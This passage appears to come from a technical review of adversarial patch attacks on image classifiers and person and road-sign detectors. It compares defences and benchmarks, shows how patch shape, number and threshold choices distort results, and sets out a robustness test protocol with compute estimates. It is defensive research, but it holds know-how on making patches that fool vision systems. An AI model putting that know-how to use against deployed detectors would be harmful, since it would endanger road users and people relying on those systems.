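| Network | One patch, 1% of the image | One patch, 10% | One patch, 50% | Four patches, 10% in total | Eight patches, 10% in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, undefended | 33.6 | 91.6 | 100.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
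| VGG16, patch-trained | 13.1 | 34.2 | 96.1 | 79.5 | 95.7 |
| CompNet | 2.7 | 7.8 | 71.8 | 24.9 | 49.2 |

Patch training helped a great deal against one patch covering 10% of the image, but the benefit disappeared when the attacker divided the same area into eight patches. Some loss is to be expected, because eight small patches can cover more of the useful details than one large patch, and the CompNet also became less robust. The CompNet still resisted about half of the attacks, though, so many of the pictures must have shown enough of the object to recognise it, and the patch-trained network hadn't learned to use that evidence.

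This is fairly strong evidence against general tolerance of occlusion in that network, although the test patches also had different textures from the training patches. Texture recognition doesn't fully explain the results either. Sparse-RS, which adjusts individual pixels by random search, succeeded 75.4% of the time with one patch covering 10% of the image, more than twice the rate of the texture attack, even though its patches are probably more like the noisy ones from training.

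The comparison is limited because Cosgrove and colleagues used only attacks that don't need gradients, and an attacker who knew how a CompNet works might do better. The CompNet also tolerated patches at the expense of clean accuracy on German traffic signs, which was 61.7%, compared with 95.5% for the patch-trained VGG16. It had trouble telling apart signs that differ only in small details, such as speed limits. Adjusting its features and combining it with an ordinary network raised clean accuracy to 93.0%, but also raised the texture attack's success rate from 23.7% to 64.4%.

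A CompNet can also produce a map of the positions it treated as covered. In one example, the attack pasted pieces of wheels onto the image, and the network marked them as occluders. An ordinary patch-trained network does not produce one, but researchers could use attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output. If the network tolerates occlusion, the patch should contribute almost nothing and the visible parts of the object should contribute most. If it uses the patch as a clue, the patch should raise the score for the correct answer.

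Photographs of objects partly hidden by things such as lampposts or leaves would provide another direct test, because natural occluders carry no optimised pattern and look nothing like the training patches. Neither Cosgrove and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues report an attribution test or a natural-occlusion test of their patch-trained networks. The trained DINO would be a good detector to test first, since an attribution map could show whether it finds a patched sign by the sign's outline or by the patch.

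## How to test a patch-trained model on unseen patches

Benchmarks for adversarial patches rarely include patch-trained models. REAP, the road-sign benchmark by Hingun and colleagues, is an exception. The others are still useful for designing a test, because they show which factors a tester can vary and what goes wrong when a test varies too few or too many of them at once.

### What existing benchmarks vary

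Two benchmarks supply ready-made patches. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,011 photographs of printed patches, and *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) contains ten digital patches. Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences for person detectors under the same rules. *AdvScene*, proposed in 2026, measures how one patch performs from many viewpoints in a reconstructed scene. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, also proposed in 2026, compares small vision-language models with detectors.

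| Benchmark | What varies | What stays fixed | Patch-trained models | New patches for each tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT, by Braunegg and colleagues | Position, distance, angle, light | 60 printed patches | None | No |
| ImageNet-Patch, by Pintor and colleagues | Position, rotation | Ten squares of 50 by 50 pixels | None, though some models trained against whole-image noise | No |
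| Zheng and colleagues | Attack method, detector, size, shape, number | The task of finding people | None of the ordinary kind | Only in a separate adaptive test |
| *AdvScene* | Viewpoint, distance, camera settings | One patch per scene | None | Yes, from one view |
| *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* | Model, source of images | A square on the middle of the person | None | Yes |

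APRICOT's 60 patches cover ten target objects, two shapes and three undefended detectors. Each patch is meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there. Twenty volunteers photographed the patches with their phones in public places, so the conditions varied naturally but were hardly controlled. In 947 of the photographs, the patch covers less than 10% of the image, so they offer little evidence about large patches.

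The patches made on Faster R-CNN produced their target object in 50% of digital tests on that detector and in 17% of photographs with printed patches. The printed patches were also smaller, generally covering about 2% of the image compared with 5% to 25% for the digital ones, so printing doesn't explain all of the drop.

In a more controlled test, Zheng and colleagues ran eight attack methods on all 11 undefended detectors and five more methods on one or two detectors each. They applied each of the resulting 94 universal patches to 1,000 images. None of the defences is a detector trained only to find people despite patches. The closest are Segment and Complete, whose patch-finding network is trained against attacks on itself, and Ad-YOLO.

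Zheng and colleagues' comparison of shapes changes the attack method along with the shape. The squares came from an attack called T-SEA and the rectangles from another called AdvCloak, so Ad-YOLO's drop from 67.2% to 18.3% AP50 could be due to either the shape or the attack. NAPGuard, a defence that draws boxes around patches, scored 78.5% with squares, 52.2% with rectangles, and between 74% and 78% with circles, dog shapes and cartoon figures. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that NAPGuard performs worse with irregular shapes than with squares and rectangles.

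*AdvScene* uses software to build a three-dimensional model of a real scene from photographs. The attacker optimises a patch for one viewpoint, and the software attaches it to an object in the model. The software then renders 2,457 views per scene by changing nine properties, such as distance and camera angle, one at a time.

To check the renderings, the researchers printed patches for seven objects and photographed them from many positions. The attack succeeded in 45.3% of the photographs and 46.0% of the matching renderings. When they instead pasted a flat, transformed patch into each image, it succeeded in 51.7%. The gap between flat and printed patches was much larger from less than a metre away and at angles of 45 degrees or more, where the printed patches worked 0.2% of the time and the flat patches worked 59.9% of the time.

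The close overall match between photographs and renderings also hides errors that partly cancel out. In nearly straight-on views from 3 metres or more, the attack succeeded in 42.2% of the renderings but only 24.7% of the photographs.

### Why a fixed set of patches can overstate robustness

A fixed set of patches contains only a few of the patterns an attacker could choose, so a model's error on the set is a lower limit on its error under attack. A model that does badly on the set is vulnerable, but one that does well may still fail against other patches.

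Patches can lower accuracy much more on a network they were optimised on than on other networks, as results from Pintor and colleagues suggest. The researchers optimised their patches on three networks, including ResNet-18, and then tested them on others. Without a patch, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet were both 69.7% accurate. With the patches, accuracy fell to 28.9% for ResNet-18 and 46.9% for GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet may be somewhat more robust, but the patches were also not optimised on it.

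A patch-trained model has an advantage over patches made before its training. Lee and colleagues found that their detector lost nearly all its protection when they optimised new ones. Bayer and colleagues call a patch made on a hardened detector a "2nd-order" patch. If the defender trains against that patch too, the resulting model must be tested on another set of new patches.

Patches in a fixed set may also have a lot in common. The ten patches in Kumar and Agarwal's patch-detection study came from ImageNet-Patch. All ten are the same size and were made with the same algorithm and the same three networks, so the "unseen" ones were new only in a narrow sense.

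Holding out whole attack methods is a stricter test. Zheng and colleagues retrained Segment and Complete and Ad-YOLO on a varied set of patches that excluded the AdvCloak attack. On five attack methods that were in the training set, the two defences scored within 2 points of each other. Against AdvCloak, Segment and Complete scored 71.3% and Ad-YOLO scored 22.4%.

Keeping the patch unchanged makes sense for measuring how well an existing sticker works as a car drives past it, as *AdvScene* does. To test a patch-trained model this way, researchers should optimise the sticker against that model before holding it constant.

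Old patches are still worth running as an extra attack. If they do more harm than new ones, the new attack has probably failed to find good patches. A better attack might also defeat PAD, a defence that Zheng and colleagues describe as robust to adaptive attacks, because their attack couldn't follow gradients through it.

### Finding the patch and finding the person

Some papers judge a defence by how accurately it locates patches. Zheng and colleagues measured this as overlap, the number of pixels in both the true patch and the predicted patch divided by the number in at least one of them. The table shows overlap and person detection, both in percent, for patches from the AdvPatch attack.

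| Defence | Overlap with the patch | AP50 for people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.9 |
| Segment and Complete | 20.9 | 52.4 |
| Ad-YOLO | 17.9 | 57.3 |
| PAD | 21.4 | 68.4 |
| NutNet | 20.8 | 72.3 |
| NAPGuard | 65.2 | 74.4 |

Four of the defences have nearly the same overlap, but their AP50 differs by up to 20 points. NAPGuard's overlap is three times NutNet's, but its AP50 is only 2 points higher. Across all the hiding attacks, NAPGuard located patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet.

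Patch size can affect the two measures in opposite ways. The defences located larger patches more accurately but protected person detection less well against them, probably because removing a large patch still leaves much of the person hidden.

The overlap score also depends on how it is averaged across images. Suppose a defence perfectly locates a 900-pixel patch in one image and misses a 100-pixel patch in another. Its overlap is 90% if the pixels are pooled and 50% if each image counts equally.

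A model can also learn to locate patches without learning anything about adversarial patterns. Braunegg and colleagues trained two detectors to find everyday objects and patches, one with patches of random noise and the other with adversarial patches. They detected the printed patches almost equally well, with an AP50 of 93.6% and 94.3% respectively. An ordinary patch-trained model doesn't report where the patch is anyway, so it is more natural to measure how well it does its original task.

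Average scores can hide bad failures. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each averaged about 76% AP50 across attacks and detectors, but their lowest scores for any combination of attack and detector were 55.8%, 41.0% and 46.9%, respectively.

Attack success rates also depend on how confident a detector must be before a box counts. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, the success rate against the undefended detector GDINO-Tiny was 4.5% at a confidence threshold of 0.1 and 81.2% at 0.4. Average precision doesn't depend on a single threshold because it uses the whole ranking of boxes. A success rate should be reported with its threshold, and preferably at several thresholds.

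The framework counts only people whom a model still detects with a grey square over them, which removes the effect of occlusion. But this gives each model its own set of test images, and the measure can't show when a patch helps the detector, as patches seemed to help the trained DINO on road signs. Testing every model on the same images and reporting accuracy with no patch, with the grey square and with the adversarial patch avoids both problems.

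The framework also distinguishes between missing boxes, boxes drawn on the patch and boxes drawn elsewhere. This distinction would be useful for patch-trained detectors, since many boxes on the patch would suggest that the detector treats the patch as a sign of an object.

### A test protocol

A fair test of an image classifier or detector could go as follows:

1. Write down the training threat set, including the patch's size, shape, positions, number and pixel limits, and the length of the training attack. Note which test patches fit inside a training patch and which don't.
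2. Attack the model with its training patches, using many more steps than in training. If it fails here, it has little robustness to carry over.
3. Change one property at a time. Keep the area constant when changing the shape or number. Then combine changes, because a model may withstand a new shape and a new position separately but not together.
4. Optimise new patches for every condition and every model. Keep at least one attack method out of all decisions about training.
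5. Start the attack from noise, photographs and smooth patterns, with several restarts of each. Use at least 1,000 steps, and run a sample of images for longer to see whether the error is still rising.
6. For image-specific patches, count an image as wrong if any run fools the model. For a universal patch, choose the most harmful pattern on one set of images and score it on another.
7. Put a neutral occluder of the same size and shape exactly where each patch ended up.
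8. Attack an undefended model of the same type in the same way, and calculate the recovered share.
9. Report accuracy without a patch, with the neutral occluder and under attack, and give the uncertainty of each figure.

Universal patches need separate treatment in step 6 because the attacker must use one pattern for every image. Taking the worst of many universal patches for each image would assume that the attacker can change the sticker between photographs.

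In step 7, a plain fill is safer than noise for patch-trained models. Bagley and colleagues use both a blank black screen and random noise in their physical tests.

The uncertainty from having a limited number of images is easy to estimate. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error for a measured accuracy of 50% is about 3 points with 1,000 images and 6 points with 250. With only 40 images, as in the stop-sign test by Wu and colleagues, it is about 9 points at an accuracy of 90%.

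This margin doesn't account for randomness in training or in the attack. Yan and colleagues repeated their attack on an undefended YOLOv5 with four random seeds and got similar results each time. Attacks on a patch-trained model may vary more, since most restarts can fail before one succeeds. Training several copies of the model would show how much the result depends on the training run.

### Counting the attack runs

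Suppose a CIFAR-10 network was trained against 8 by 8 pixel squares in the upper half of the image. A tester might try patches with areas of 36, 64, 100 and 144 pixels, equal to squares with sides of 6, 8, 10 and 12 pixels. The patches could be squares, rectangles four times as long as they are high, or hollow frames. They could be placed only in the upper half, only in the lower half, or anywhere in the image.

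The test has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 conditions. Each condition requires 15 runs per image and network, with five restarts for each of three starting patterns. Testing the patch-trained network and an undefended one therefore takes 1,080 runs per image.

| Plan | Conditions | Networks | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 36 | 2 | 1,080 |
| Full grid with one, two or four patches | 108 | 2 | 3,240 |
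| The same, with three trained copies of the network | 108 | 4 | 6,480 |
| One change at a time, with one patch | 8 | 2 | 240 |
| One change at a time, including number, plus four combinations | 14 | 4 | 840 |

With 1,000 images and 1,000 steps per run, the first plan requires 1.08 billion attack steps. That would take 30 hours at an assumed 10,000 steps a second, or 25 days at 500 steps a second, which might be realistic for larger photographs. Searching for harmful positions would add to this.

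The last plan needs fewer runs than the first, even though it also varies the number of patches and includes three trained copies of the model. It can miss combinations that the model handles badly, so its four combinations should be the ones most likely to make the model fail, such as the largest frame in the lower half.

The tester can also skip some attack runs without weakening the test. Once a run fools a network on an image, the remaining runs for that image and condition are unnecessary. An undefended network usually fails on the first run, so this removes most of its runs. A successful 6 by 6 patch also counts as a success for any larger square that can cover it, and a successful patch in either half counts under the "anywhere" rule. The tester can therefore start with the smallest patches and skip images that the attack has already beaten. This doesn't work between frames of different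 sizes, because a small frame may not fit inside the solid part of a larger one.

If the plan still takes too much compute, using fewer images is better than using fewer attack steps. Going from 1,000 images to 250 cuts the compute by three-quarters and roughly doubles the margin of error. Using fewer steps can make a weak model look robust, and you couldn't tell from the results by how much.

Tests with printed patches need to be much smaller than digital tests. A tester could choose three conditions from the digital results and, for each one, print a patch made on the trained model, a patch made on the undefended model and a plain grey card. Photographing these nine prints at three distances, five angles and two light levels takes 270 photographs per scene. The tester can then run both models on every photograph.
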